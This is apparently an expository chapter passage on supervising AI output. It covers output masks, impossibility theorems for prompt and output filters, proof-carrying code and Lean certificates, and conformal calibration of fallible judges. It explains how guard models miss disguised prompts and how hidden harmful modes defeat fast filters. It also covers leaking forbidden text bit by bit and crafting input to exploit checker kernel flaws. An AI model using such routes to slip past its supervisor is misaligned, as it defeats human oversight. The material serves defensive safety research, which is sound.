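Verma's results suggest that masks can lower accuracy. All the prompts asked for JSON, and the only difference was whether a mask enforced it. On 200 school-level mathematics problems, the mask lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 1.2 percentage points and Llama-3.1-8B's from 80.5% to 55.2%. The proof doesn't rule out such a drop, because the mask applied from the first token and could have changed the reasoning as well as the answer. Verma also shows that such tests can easily go wrong. In an early run, Qwen3-8B scored only 27% even with no required format, because a length limit had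 cut off its reasoning.

The model's ability seems to matter too. In *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% with or without structured output, while the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 lost as much as 36 points. The paper proposes that formatting competes with reasoning when a task is near the limit of what a model can do. But Haiku 4.5 lost nothing in the tests by Lee and colleagues, so a result for one set of tasks may not hold for another.

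Researchers agree more on the remedy, which is to let the model reason before the mask applies. CRANE, which alternates between free and masked text, gained up to 10 points on symbolic reasoning. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) masks only the final answer and reports improvements of up to 32% over CRANE, whose grammar had excluded functions that some solutions needed, such as rounding. Lee and colleagues had the model answer freely and then reformat its answer in a second call. This significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in 2, but it roughly doubled the number of tokens. A builder still has to test the chosen model with and without the mask, using the same prompt and the real schema.

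### Valid form and wrong content

Verma measured how much enforcing a valid format improves the accuracy of tool calls, using a benchmark that compares each call with the expected function and arguments. Without a mask, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B always produced valid calls, about 55% of which were correct, and adding the mask changed neither figure. For Qwen3-8B, the mask raised validity from 84.5% to 100%, but correct calls rose only from 52% to 57.5%. Mistral-7B also called a tool in 54% of the cases where it should have called none, and a mask that only checks the form of a call does not prevent that.

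A schema can restrict values as well as format. For the email and payments assistant, a mask could limit the recipient of a transfer to a list of known names and the amount to whole numbers up to the cap. It could not ensure that the recipient is the person the user meant. The body of an email is harder to restrict because the schema describes it only as a string of characters, so the mask would allow a false statement or a stranger's medical history.

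## Properties of meaning that a weaker filter cannot decide

To enforce the assistant's policy on personal data without blocking harmless emails, a supervisor has to recognise personal data in ordinary prose. An automaton could do this in principle, because emails have a maximum length, so only finitely many break the policy, and an automaton can recognise any finite list. But a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ texts of 100 tokens, too many for anyone to list the ones that break the policy.

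An automaton can be small when the forbidden texts share a form, as payment card numbers do, but personal data often has no such form. The sentence "The woman in room 12 has diabetes" reveals a diagnosis to a recipient who knows who is in room 12, and very little to anyone else. If an earlier email named her, the supervisor has to store that information and recognise every way of referring to her.

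Whether a text is harmful can also depend on facts that are not in it. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, gives the example of an AI system that helps a pharmaceutical company optimise a protein interaction. The work may be harmless until a pathogen appears that relies on a closely related interaction. A supervisor that reads only the text cannot determine whether such a pathogen exists, however much computation it has. Theorists have mostly studied a different obstacle, where the supervisor has all the relevant information but may not have enough computation to use it.

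### What undecidability rules out

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes syntactic rules, such as a ban on listed slurs, from semantic rules, such as a ban on instructions for illegal acts. A filter can enforce a syntactic rule by looking for a pattern, but the paper argues that no filter can reliably enforce semantic rules. It starts with programs, because models write code and a provider may want to block malware.

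The argument uses Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in the theory of computation. Under this theorem, if a property concerns what programs do, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that property.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, shows why with a program that runs some other computation and then performs a forbidden action. The program is safe exactly when the computation never ends. A filter that classified all such programs correctly could therefore tell whether any given computation ends, which no algorithm can do. One such program searches for an even number above two that is not the sum of two primes, and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. To certify this program, a filter would have to prove Goldbach's conjecture, which was still open in November 2026.

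Glukhov and colleagues concede that Rice's theorem does not strictly apply to real systems, because it assumes unlimited memory. A limit on running time also makes the question decidable, since the filter can run each program until it reaches the limit. But Pérez-Acle proves that an always-correct checker must use almost the whole time limit on some programs, which is too long for a supervisor that has to answer in milliseconds.

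What a supervisor can guarantee also depends on where it is placed. A filter that reads code has to predict what the program will do, but a supervisor placed between the program and the safe can let the program run and block any call that would open the safe. Watching the program can't prove that it will never attempt that call, but the supervisor doesn't need such a proof to block it. It has to judge the code itself only if the program will run beyond its reach, for example on a user's own computer.

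### Exact and over-cautious filters

An exact filter blocks every violation and nothing else. For example, if the policy forbids programs that delete files, an exact filter blocks all programs that delete files and allows all others. Rice's theorem rules out an exact filter for programs, but it does not rule out a filter that blocks every violation and also blocks some compliant programs.

| Filter | Violations it misses | Compliant programs it blocks |
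|---|---|---|
| Permits only programs in a language that cannot delete files | None | All programs in other languages |
| Permits only programs that someone has proved safe | None | All safe programs without a proof |
| Blocks everything | None | All of them |
| Runs each program on an isolated copy for one minute and blocks it if it deletes a file | Programs that delete files later | None |

A builder can guarantee that the restricted language, the proofs and the total block keep out every violation. The one-minute test comes with no such guarantee, but it may be the most useful filter in practice if nobody is trying to defeat it.

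A filter's builder can reduce its over-caution but never eliminate it. Pérez-Acle proves that any checkable set of rules that admits only safe programs leaves out some safe program about as long as the rules themselves. The builder could extend the rules to admit that program, but the new rules would leave out another one. So no filter of this kind is maximally permissive. In the finite-state problems, by contrast, every specification has a largest controllable part.

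The builder may not need the most permissive filter. Pérez-Acle proposes a more modest goal, a checkable list that contains every program the filter must admit and none it must refuse. If a company only needs to run 200 payroll scripts and has established that each is safe, a list of those scripts is enough. The email assistant could also be limited to pre-written sentences when it writes to someone who is not on the approved list. It could then confirm an appointment with the new plumber but not describe the leak.

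### Answers with a hidden meaning

Glukhov and colleagues give another argument, which also covers texts of limited length. They assume that the model can rewrite its answer in any reversible way the user describes, and that the user may be able to reverse the rewriting when the filter cannot. They also count a rewritten version of a forbidden text as forbidden if the user can reverse it. For any text the filter permits and any text it forbids, some reversible rewriting turns the forbidden text into the permitted one. The permitted text might then be a rewritten version of the forbidden one, so the filter has to forbid it too. The filter must therefore permit either every text or none.

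The proof requires the filter to block any text that could be a disguised violation, so it applies only to filters that must never miss one. It also counts disguises that would be useless to an attacker. For example, only someone who already has a particular recipe could design a rewriting that turns it into "Good morning". Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker would normally need a rewriting they can design without knowing the output in advance.

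A filter can limit how much information gets out, even if it cannot tell what an answer means to the user. A choice among 1,000 approved replies conveys at most about ten bits. But information adds up over many requests. Glukhov and colleagues show that, in the worst case, a filter with only two permitted outputs can let a forbidden text through one bit at a time. A builder who relies on approved replies therefore also has to limit the number of requests.

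The all-or-nothing result does not apply to a filter that also reads the prompt, because the prompt may reveal how the user will interpret the answer. But the filter then has to understand the prompt.

### Prompt filters that are faster than the model

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, study whether a filter can recognise harmful prompts if it has much less computation than the model. Their main theorem rests on four assumptions:

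- Ordinary users send varied, harmless prompts, and the filter has to accept nearly all of them.
- The builder may train the filter on data and on the model's answers to test prompts, but the filter has no access to the model's weights when it is in use.
- The filter runs much faster than the model.
- Time-lock puzzles exist. These are cryptographic puzzles that are quick to create but take a preset amount of computation to solve, and using more processors does not shorten the wait.

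Under these assumptions, for any source of ordinary prompts, there exist a model and a source of adversarial prompts that make the model produce harmful outputs. No filter this fast can tell these adversarial prompts from the ordinary ones. The model has enough computation to uncover the harmful request in such a prompt, but the filter does not have enough time to do the same work.

Let b be the filter's false-block rate on ordinary prompts and m its miss rate on adversarial ones. A filter that cannot tell them apart blocks both at nearly the same rate, so

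m ≥ 1 − b − η

where η is a small number that allows for a slight ability to tell them apart. A filter that blocks 2% of ordinary prompts therefore misses about 98% of the adversarial ones. To block half of the adversarial prompts, it would have to block about half of the ordinary ones.

*Lecture 18* (Marinov and Fitzgerald, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture by Greg Gluch, states how large the gap between the filter and the model must be. If the model takes time t per token, the theorem covers filters whose running time grows more slowly than t^ε, for some constant ε between 0 and 1. For example, if ε were one half, the filter would take roughly a million steps when the model takes a trillion. A guard model 50 times smaller than the model it watches is not automatically covered by the theorem. But the gap in steps can be much larger than the gap in size, because the model may write thousands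 of tokens of reasoning while the guard makes one short judgement.

Ball and colleagues also prove results for more powerful filters. Polynomial-time filters include essentially every filter that counts as efficient in theory. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

| What the filter checks | Cryptographic assumption | Filters covered | What the proof requires |
|---|---|---|---|
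| Prompts | Time-lock puzzles exist | Those much faster than the model | A model with a hidden harmful mode |
| Prompts | One-way functions exist | All polynomial-time filters | Such a model, sharing a secret key with the attacker |
| Prompts | Public-key encryption exists | All polynomial-time filters | Such a model, with a public key that the filter also knows |
| Outputs | Time-lock puzzles exist | All polynomial-time filters, even those slower than the model | A model whose outputs cause harm that is very hard to compute |

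### Output filters and harm that is hard to foresee

An output filter has more information than a prompt filter because it reads both the prompt and the answer. Ball and colleagues note that an output filter is trivial to build if harm is easy to recognise in the answer, so their theorem is of interest when harm is hard to assess. Their example is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients.

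For every model with sufficiently varied outputs, there provably exist a second model of similar speed and a measure of harm such that the second model's outputs are harmful by that measure, but no efficient filter can distinguish them from the first model's outputs. This holds even if the filter uses more computation than the model. The result depends on a difference in computing power between the filter and the outside world, because working out the harm may take far more computation than either the filter or the model has.

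Both the measure of harm and the model are chosen for the proof, so the theorem does not show that any particular policy is hard to enforce. It does not rule out a filter that looks for home addresses written in plain text. It is more relevant to a policy against emails that a determined recipient could combine with other records to identify a patient, because checking for this could take a great deal of computation.

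### What "there exists a model" implies

Marinov and Fitzgerald caution that the theorem on prompt filters does not show that any given deployed model is vulnerable. The proof uses an ordinary model with an added harmful mode that ordinary prompts almost never trigger. An honestly trained model may have no such mode.

The theorem rules out a fast prompt filter that works for every model. A company that sells a fast filter therefore cannot truthfully guarantee that it works without assuming something about the models it protects. Testing a model on ordinary prompts cannot confirm that assumption, because the model in the proof behaves normally on almost all of them.

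Ball and colleagues acknowledge that their models are contrived, but in 2025 they replied that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have repeatedly become real ones. They cited the theft of more than $60 million from smart contracts on Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network, through a flaw that had seemed purely theoretical.

The revised version of *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) adds experiments with two guard models from 2024. Of 1,097 known attack prompts, Llama Guard 2 let 34% through and ShieldGemma let 79% through. When the researchers disguised the prompts, the figures were 66% to 88% for Llama Guard 2 and 78% to 92% for ShieldGemma, depending on the disguise. An ordinary program could undo these disguises almost instantly, so a better filter might catch them, whereas the theorem concerns disguises that no fast filter can detect.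 The experiments therefore show that these two filters were weak, but do not show that the theorem explains their weakness.

Another objection is that the theorems describe the worst case. Pérez-Acle ran simulations with 2.2 million random programs and concluded that the obstruction comes from adversaries and is not typical. Großmann similarly argues that proofs that verifying models is hard do not show that every restricted property is hard to verify. But attackers look for the worst case, so typical performance is reassuring only if nobody is trying to defeat the filter. Großmann cites a 2026 study in which Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian found that prompt-injection classifiers did little better than chance against attacks that manipulate context. They argue that fixed policies either admit such attacks or block legitimate requests.

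### Whether judgement can be separated from intelligence

Ball and colleagues (2025) concluded that an aligned AI system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgement, so a filter outside the model cannot make it safe. They argue that a filter much weaker than the model can fail, while a filter as powerful as the model would itself need to be aligned. A builder who trusts the powerful filter has little reason to keep using the untrusted model. They direct this argument partly at a proposal by Bengio and colleagues (2025) to monitor AI agents with a "Scientist AI", a system that explains the world but pursues no goals of its own.

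In the 2026 version, Ball and colleagues now write that filtering requires computation comparable to the model's and access to its weights. This claim is stronger than their theorem on prompt filters, which leaves open what filters only somewhat faster than the model can do. The claim also does not show that a filter as powerful as the model would succeed, and Marinov and Fitzgerald note that such a filter might itself be open to attack.

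None of these theorems covers a supervisor that can see the model's internals. Glukhov and colleagues also considered only inputs and outputs. With access to the weights, a supervisor could look for a harmful mode directly, but this may be difficult too. Großmann cites a proof that verifying even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete.

The argument about judgement also applies only to policies that require judgement. The transfer cap requires none, so it holds even for a model with a hidden harmful mode. For some policies about meaning, a small checker may be enough if the model has to supply a proof that the checker can verify.

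### Does harmful output level off above zero?

Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, looked for a limit of this kind experimentally. For each prompt, a filter drew up to 1, 4, 16 or 64 answers from a model and chose one. The simplest filter used keywords to score each answer's risk and chose the answer with the lowest score. A separate keyword rule then labelled the chosen answer as harmful or safe. The table gives the share of the simplest filter's choices that were labelled harmful.

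| Model | Up to 1 answer | Up to 16 answers | Up to 64 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 42% | 28% | 26% |
| Nemotron-Super, 70 billion | 31% | 18% | 15% |
| Nemotron-3-Super, 120 billion | 24% | 12% | 9% |

More elaborate filters also reduced the rate, but not to zero. Dutt and colleagues call what remains a "harm floor" and give theoretical reasons to expect one. Training makes harmful outputs unlikely but not impossible, so all the answers in any fixed number of draws might be harmful, leaving the filter no safe one to choose.

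But the chance of this falls quickly as the number of draws grows. If every answer independently had a 42% chance of being harmful, all 16 answers would be harmful for only about one prompt in a million, so the measured rate of 28% must have another cause. Either the keyword score often ranks a harmful answer as the safest, or the model almost always gives answers labelled harmful for certain prompts. Dutt and colleagues also derive a lower bound for filters that can query only statistics about the model's answers. The bound is proportional to d/m, where d measures how complex the set of harmful outputs can be and m is the number of queries, so it too approaches zero as m grows.

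Labelling errors alone can create a floor on the measured failure rate. The labelling rule treats step-by-step instructions and exploit terminology as signs of harm, but some of the prompts ask about security in an educational or analytical setting. If the rule labels a legitimate explanation as harmful, a perfect filter will let it through and be counted as having failed. The rule can also miss harmful text that contains none of its keywords, so the true rates could be higher or lower than the measured ones.

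The levelling off is also less clear for the larger models. For the largest model in the table, the rate fell by a quarter between 16 and 64 answers, and might have kept falling with more. The filters had to return one of the model's answers, so they could not bring the rate to zero by always returning a fixed refusal.

Dutt and colleagues present the results as evidence of residual risk in the settings they tested, not as a lower bound for all safety mechanisms. The measurements show the limits of particular keyword scores. To test for a general limit, researchers would need labels checked by people, filters that can refuse, and a count of the harmless answers those filters block.

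## Making the model supply evidence that a small checker can verify

A filter that judges outputs unaided may need as much computation as the model that wrote them. The builder can avoid this by requiring the model to attach evidence that its output complies with the policy. The supervisor blocks the output unless the evidence passes a check. The supervisor can then be much weaker than the model, as long as checking the evidence is much easier than producing it.

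### Finding a solution and checking it

Suppose the model has to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051. Trying the primes in order takes 23 divisions, because the first prime that divides 8,051 is 83, the 23rd prime. Checking the answer, 83 × 97, takes one multiplication. For a 40-digit number, the same search can take more than 10¹⁸ divisions, but the check is still one multiplication.

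The numbers 83 and 97 are a certificate for the claim that 8,051 is not prime, because their product is 8,051. A wrong pair would fail the multiplication check, so the supervisor does not have to trust the model. A supervisor that requires certificates never accepts a false claim of this kind, but it may block a true one if the model fails to find the factors.

### Programs that carry proofs

*Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) used this idea to let an operating system run programs from strangers. Its main example was the packet filter, a short program that an application installs inside the operating system to pick out the network traffic it wants. A faulty filter could corrupt the system's memory, so the operating system publishes a safety policy and requires a formal proof with each filter that the filter obeys it. Rice's theorem is no obstacle because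 the operating system rejects any program without a valid proof, even a safe one.

When a program arrives, the operating system

1. computes from the program's instructions a logical statement which, if true, guarantees that the program never breaks the policy,
2. checks that the attached proof is a valid proof of this statement, and
3. if so, runs the program without any further checks.

One of their examples is a table in which each entry has a tag and a data word, and a program may change the data only if the tag is not zero. The program tests the tag and then adds one to the data. The operating system works backwards through the instructions to derive a statement whose main part is "if the tag is not zero, the program may write the data word". The statement follows from the policy, and checking the proof took 1.4 milliseconds. Without the test, the statement would have been that the program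 may always write the data word, which the policy does not imply.

The first step prevents a program's author from proving something easier than the policy requires. It also protects against tampering. Necula explains in *Proof-Carrying Code* that altering the program or the proof usually makes the check fail, and that if the check still succeeds, the altered program is safe too.

Necula and Lee wrote four packet filters of 8 to 47 instructions. When it needed no human help, their software found each proof in about 5 to 10 seconds. Checking a proof took between 0.8 and 2.4 milliseconds, and the checker was about five pages of code. The filters needed no checks while running, so they were about ten times faster than the usual filters, which the operating system interpreted step by step.

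They considered automatic proof generation one of the most serious obstacles to wider use. They pointed out that a programmer can make a proof easier by adding a check to the program, though this makes the program somewhat slower. If the supervisor rejects a language model's code, the model can likewise rewrite it in a form that the model can prove safe.

### How Lean checks a proof

The largest examples of this approach are now in mathematics. People and AI systems write theorems and proofs in the programming language Lean, and a comparatively small program called the kernel checks them.

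Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as an object of that type. A proof of "A implies B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. When a proof applies this function to some object p, the kernel works out what p proves and rejects the whole proof if p proves anything other than A, even something similar. Some steps are calculations. To confirm that 2 + 2 = 4, for example, the kernel evaluates both sides and compares the results. *Type Checking in Lean 4* lists inferring types, simplifying expressions and comparing them among the kernel's core operations. Necula and Lee's checker also checked types. A checker for Lean proofs is longer than theirs but still small. According to *Formal Verification is catching up with cutting-edge Mathematics*, the core of one version has just over 1,000 lines of code, or over 5,000 with the modules it uses.

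The kernel checks only the finished proof, so the size and honesty of the model that wrote it make no difference. A mistake or a deliberate trick in the argument produces a step of the wrong type, which the kernel rejects.

Producing a proof can take far more work than checking it, as OpenAI's proofs from autumn 2026 show. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. noze's *Navier-Stokes and augmented intellectual work* reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked for 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 hours to write it in Lean. They produced 130 billion tokens in all.

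In October OpenAI released 372 more results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, it is NP-hard to find even a slightly better approximation than a standard method gives. The day after the release, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that the proof had a Lean certificate, but that humans had apparently understood almost none of the new proofs yet. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof of the conjecture for years, found much of the text unclear. Lean's kernel only has to check that each step has the right type, whereas a guard model judging the text by reading it would have needed to follow an argument that experts could not yet follow.

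### What still has to be trusted

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberately misleading ones. For such proofs it recommends a tool called comparator. The builder first writes a file that contains the theorem with a gap in place of the proof. The model then submits a version with the gap filled, and comparator accepts it only if

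- the theorem and every definition it depends on are exactly the same as in the builder's file,
- all the kernels that the builder has selected accept the proof, and
- the proof uses only the axioms that the builder permits.

Comparator processes the model's file in an isolated environment because Lean files can contain code that runs before the kernel checks the proof. A supervisor needs the same precaution for any evidence that is more than plain data.

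The supervisor must first trust the kernel, and kernels have had flaws. In July 2026 Lean's kernel accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem in number theory, which Ramana Kumar had produced with the help of AI. The developers fixed the flaw an hour after receiving a report, according to the *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. They have also fixed three more flaws, which a researcher at OpenAI found with the company's internal models, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026). Any one of these flaws would have let a model prove anything, since every statement follows from a contradiction. The flaws required specially constructed input, so they matter little to mathematicians checking their own work, but a model trying to deceive its supervisor might construct such input.

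Comparator can require several independently written kernels to agree, which helps unless they share a flaw, and at least one of the September flaws also affected an independent kernel. The same release limits the size of the numbers the kernel will compute, because a short proof could otherwise require a calculation that fills many gigabytes of memory. A supervisor should set its own limits on time and memory and treat a proof as missing if checking it exceeds them.

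The second thing is the axioms, the statements that a proof may use without proving them. Lean has three standard ones, and an author can add others. For example, the software repository *p-neq-np-lean* offers a "machine-verified" proof that P ≠ NP, a major open problem. The proof relies on two added axioms, which the repository describes as classical results. Even if the kernel accepts every step, this only shows that P ≠ NP follows from those two axioms as the author wrote them. A supervisor can detect added axioms automatically, but someone has to decide whether they are true.

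The third is the match between the formal statement and the intended claim, which no kernel can check. Checking this match is far less work than checking the proof. For ten results that OpenAI released in August 2026, noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* notes that a reader has to compare twelve formal statements with the original problems instead of reading 249 pages. But the comparison can reveal a real difference. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reported that the published proof was for a narrower claim than the one OpenAI had announced.

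In mathematics, people have to make this comparison for every new theorem, but the builder of a supervisor may only have to make it once, because the same policy applies to every output.

### Code with a proof that it works

A supervisor can apply the same rule to code that a model writes by accepting a program only if it comes with a proof that it meets a formal specification. This is most useful for code that will run where the supervisor cannot block its actions.

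In early 2026 a general-purpose AI system translated zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, reports that the translation passed the library's tests and that the system then proved it correct for every possible input. Companies also verify code that they already use. One example, from Lean's history of the project, is Microsoft's work on cryptographic algorithms in its SymCrypt library.

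The proof covers only what its formal statement requires. A natural requirement for a compression program is that compressing a file and then decompressing it returns the original. A program that leaves every file unchanged meets this requirement without compressing anything. The requirement also puts no limit on how much time or memory the program may use.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes two bugs that a programmer later found by testing the verified version of zlib with large numbers of unusual inputs. Neither was in the part that the proofs covered. One allowed an attacker to make the program unavailable, and no formal requirement ruled this out. The other was a memory error in the software that runs Lean programs, which the proofs assume to be correct. Each bug violated one of the earlier assumptions for applying a proof to a running system. The formal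 model did not forbid the unsafe situation in the first case, and it differed from the real machine in the second.

### Models trained to prove their own answers

A model that scores 90% on an algebra test may still be wrong about the question a user has just asked. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, propose training models to prove each answer to a fixed checking program, which they call the verifier. The model gives an answer, the verifier asks a series of questions about it, and the verifier then accepts or rejects. The verifier may make random choices, so its guarantee allows for a small probability of error, s:

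- Completeness: an honest prover exists that can always convince the verifier of the correct answer.
- Soundness: for every question and every wrong answer, the verifier accepts with probability at most s, whatever the prover does.

Soundness holds even if the prover knows the verifier's code and has unlimited computing power. A builder can reduce s by repeating the whole check with fresh random choices and accepting only if every round succeeds. If s is one half, 20 rounds reduce it to less than one in a million. The supervisor also has to limit retries, because a model that submits N wrong answers gets at least one accepted with probability up to N × s.

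Verifiability separately measures how useful the model is. It is the probability β that the model gives an answer and convinces the verifier, averaged over typical questions. The verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s, so the model must be correct with probability at least β − s. An attacker who chooses unusual questions can lower β, making the supervisor block more answers, but cannot raise s.

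Finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the largest number that divides both, is a task with simple proofs. Suppose the model answers 21 for 1,071 and 462. The verifier can check that 21 divides both numbers, since 1,071 = 21 × 51 and 462 = 21 × 22. To show that no larger number does, the model supplies the multipliers 7 and −3, and the verifier checks that

7 × 462 − 3 × 1,071 = 21

Any number that divides both 462 and 1,071 also divides the left side, so it divides 21 and cannot be larger than 21. The check needs no random choices, so s is zero. Amit and colleagues trained a model on this task, and Paper Notes' *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* reports a best Verifiability of 96%. A supervisor using such a verifier would block about 4% of the answers to typical questions and release no wrong ones.

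Amit and colleagues describe two ways to train such a model. In the first, the model learns to imitate records of exchanges that the verifier accepted. In the second, the model produces its own answers and proofs, and training reinforces only those that the verifier accepts. The second method needs a model that already succeeds sometimes, so a developer can start with the first. Amit and colleagues regard reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, now a common way to train language models, as a version of the second method. But if the verifier has a flaw, this training rewards the model for exploiting it.

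Every yes-or-no question that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory has a proof system of this kind with a fast verifier. That includes the earlier problem of checking a supervisor against a plant made of many parts. But the prover may need exponential time, so a fast check does not ensure that any model can produce the proof.

### What a demand for proof blocks

OpenAI wrote Lean versions of only some of its October results. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), which lists the results in theoretical computer science and related fields, quotes the company's warning that some of the results without Lean versions "could have issues". A supervisor that required Lean proofs would have withheld all the results without them, including the correct ones. It would also have delayed the Navier–Stokes solution by the 17 hours it took to write the proof in Lean, about a fifth of the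 time it took to find the solution.

This burden shrinks as models get better at writing proofs, and the supervisor does not have to change. If the supervisor is instead a guard model, a more capable model may also be better at writing violations that the guard misses.

A signed document can serve as evidence in place of a mathematical proof. The supervisor could require the email and payments assistant to attach an invoice with the supplier's digital signature to every transfer. It would check the signature, check the recipient and amount against the invoice, and keep a list of paid invoices so that the assistant could not use one twice. The signature is easy to check and, if the supplier keeps its key secret, very hard to forge. But this rule would also block a refund to a customer, who has no reason to send an invoice.

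For most properties of ordinary language, there is no agreed formal statement to prove. The assistant's policy on personal data could be formalized as "the email contains no name, address or diagnosis from the customer database". The supervisor can check that without the model's help by searching the email for each entry. But the sentence "The woman in room 12 is on insulin" would pass if the database lists her condition as diabetes. To catch such sentences, the builder would have to define formally what a recipient could infer from a sentence.

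## Turning a fallible judge into a probability bound

For policies that nobody can state formally, such as the assistant's policy on personal data, a fallible judge can give a builder only an upper limit on how often violations get through. This limit depends on how the judge's two kinds of error trade off and how they add up over a whole task.

### The best trade-off a judge allows

A judge typically gives each output a risk score, and the supervisor blocks the output if the score is at or above a threshold θ. Raising θ lets more violations through, which increases the miss rate β, but blocks fewer compliant outputs, which reduces the false-block rate.

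Suppose a judge of outgoing emails gives only three scores:

| Score | Share of violating emails | Share of compliant emails | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 2% | 30 |
| Medium | 30% | 18% | 1.7 |
| Low | 10% | 80% | 0.125 |

The likelihood ratio is the second column divided by the third. If the supervisor blocks only high scores, it misses 40% of violations and blocks 2% of compliant emails. If it also blocks medium scores, it misses 10% of violations and blocks 20% of compliant emails. To bring the miss rate down to 5%, it must also block a random half of the low-scoring emails, which raises the false-block rate to 60%.

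The best rule that uses only these scores blocks the actions with the highest likelihood ratio first and works down until the miss rate is low enough, because each false block stops more violations where the ratio is higher. This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result in statistics. In Theorem 2, Ray applies it to supervisors and shows that, for any fixed information about a proposed action, a likelihood-ratio rule gives the lowest possible false-block rate at each miss rate. These pairs of error rates form a frontier. A wrapper that rescales the score, or an ensemble of rules that all use the same score, cannot get below it.

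A threshold reaches the frontier only if higher scores always mean higher likelihood ratios. If medium scores were the most suspicious, the supervisor should block those first. Additional information can lower the frontier but never raise it. This holds only for the best possible rule, and a particular judge with a fixed prompt may get worse when given more context. The theorem also covers only a single decision, so it does not account for how blocking changes an agent's later proposals.

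### How errors add up over an episode

If every one of H steps in an episode is a violation and the judge's errors are independent, the probability that at least one violation gets through is

1 − (1 − β)ᴴ

If a judge has a 5% miss rate at each of 50 steps and its misses are independent, the probability of at least one miss is about 92%. To keep that probability to 1%, the miss rate per step has to be about 0.02%.

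Few episodes consist entirely of violations. If each step is a violation with probability q, independently of the others, qβ replaces β in the formula. If q is 1% and the miss rate is still 5%, the judge misses at least one violation in about 2.5% of 50-step episodes. But the builder may not know q, and an attacker can raise it.

The errors may not be independent either, since a judge that misses one version of a forbidden email will probably miss a similar one. The builder can avoid assuming independence by adding up the probabilities for the individual steps, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances. A miss rate of at most δ/H, the target given earlier, therefore keeps the risk for the whole episode at or below δ, however the errors are related. For 50 steps and a 1% limit, δ/H is 0.02%, almost the same as the rate allowed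 under independence.

False blocks accumulate too. If errors are independent, a judge that blocks 2% of compliant actions will interrupt about 64% of episodes with 50 compliant steps.

Adding a second judge may not reduce missed violations, and it can block more compliant actions. Suppose two judges each miss 10% of violations and block 10% of compliant actions, and the supervisor blocks whatever either one flags. If their errors were independent, the pair would miss 1% of violations. Ray shows that a builder who doesn't know how the errors are related can conclude only that the pair misses between 0% and 10% of violations and blocks between 10% and 20% of compliant actions.

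### Calibrating on known violations

Nobody knows a judge's exact miss rate, so the builder has to choose the threshold from examples. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give a method that works for any judge, however poor, and for any distribution of scores. For a supervisor that must miss at most a share τ of violations, it has four steps:

1. Collect n known violations that played no part in training the judge.
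2. Have the judge score each of them.
3. Multiply n + 1 by τ and round down to a whole number k.
4. Use the kth lowest score as the threshold, or block everything if k is zero.

With 99 known violations and a target of 5%, k is 5, so the supervisor blocks any output that scores at least as high as the fifth-lowest of the known violations.

Under the exchangeability assumption described earlier, the next real violation's score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking. The supervisor misses the violation only if its score is below the threshold, which puts it among the k lowest. The probability of this is at most k/(n + 1), which is at most τ by the choice of k.

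Equivalently, the threshold has to satisfy

(known violations below the threshold + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ τ

The extra 1 treats the next violation as a miss. Even if no known violation scores below the threshold, the left side is 1/(n + 1), so the method cannot support a lower target. A better judge does not lower this floor, which depends only on the number of known violations. A 5% target needs at least 19 known violations, a 1% target needs 99, and the 0.02% target for the 50-step episode needs 4,999.

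A builder with recordings of whole episodes can avoid dividing the target by the number of steps. Ray counts an episode as a failure if any violation in it scores below the threshold, then applies the same method to episodes instead of single violations. A 1% limit then needs only 99 episodes, but the recorded episodes must be exchangeable with future ones. This assumption fails if violations become more frequent in use, whereas the step-by-step bound holds even if every step is a violation.

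*ToolChain-CRC* (2026) also calibrates on whole runs of tool-using agents, because several moderate risks can compound even when the final answer looks acceptable. It requires that a stricter threshold never make a run riskier, a condition that could fail if a blocked agent tries something worse. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without this condition, the true risk can be close to its maximum, whatever the target.

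### What the bound averages and counts

The guarantee is an average over possible samples, as the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes, so a particular threshold's miss rate may exceed the target. In the example with 99 violations and a 5% target, assuming independent examples and no tied scores, this happens for about 44% of possible samples. Setting the threshold at the second-lowest score instead of the fifth-lowest reduces that share to about 4%. To be 95% sure of a miss rate below 5%, the builder needs at least 59 known violations, compared with 19 for the average guarantee.

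*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) aims for this stronger kind of bound, which holds with high probability. However, it defines the risk of a text as one minus the probability that a guard model assigns to the label "safe". If the guard assigns "safe" a probability near one for a leaked diagnosis, the leak adds almost nothing to the measured risk. The bound therefore limits only the risk measured by the guard, and a builder who wants a bound on real violations needs labels from another source.

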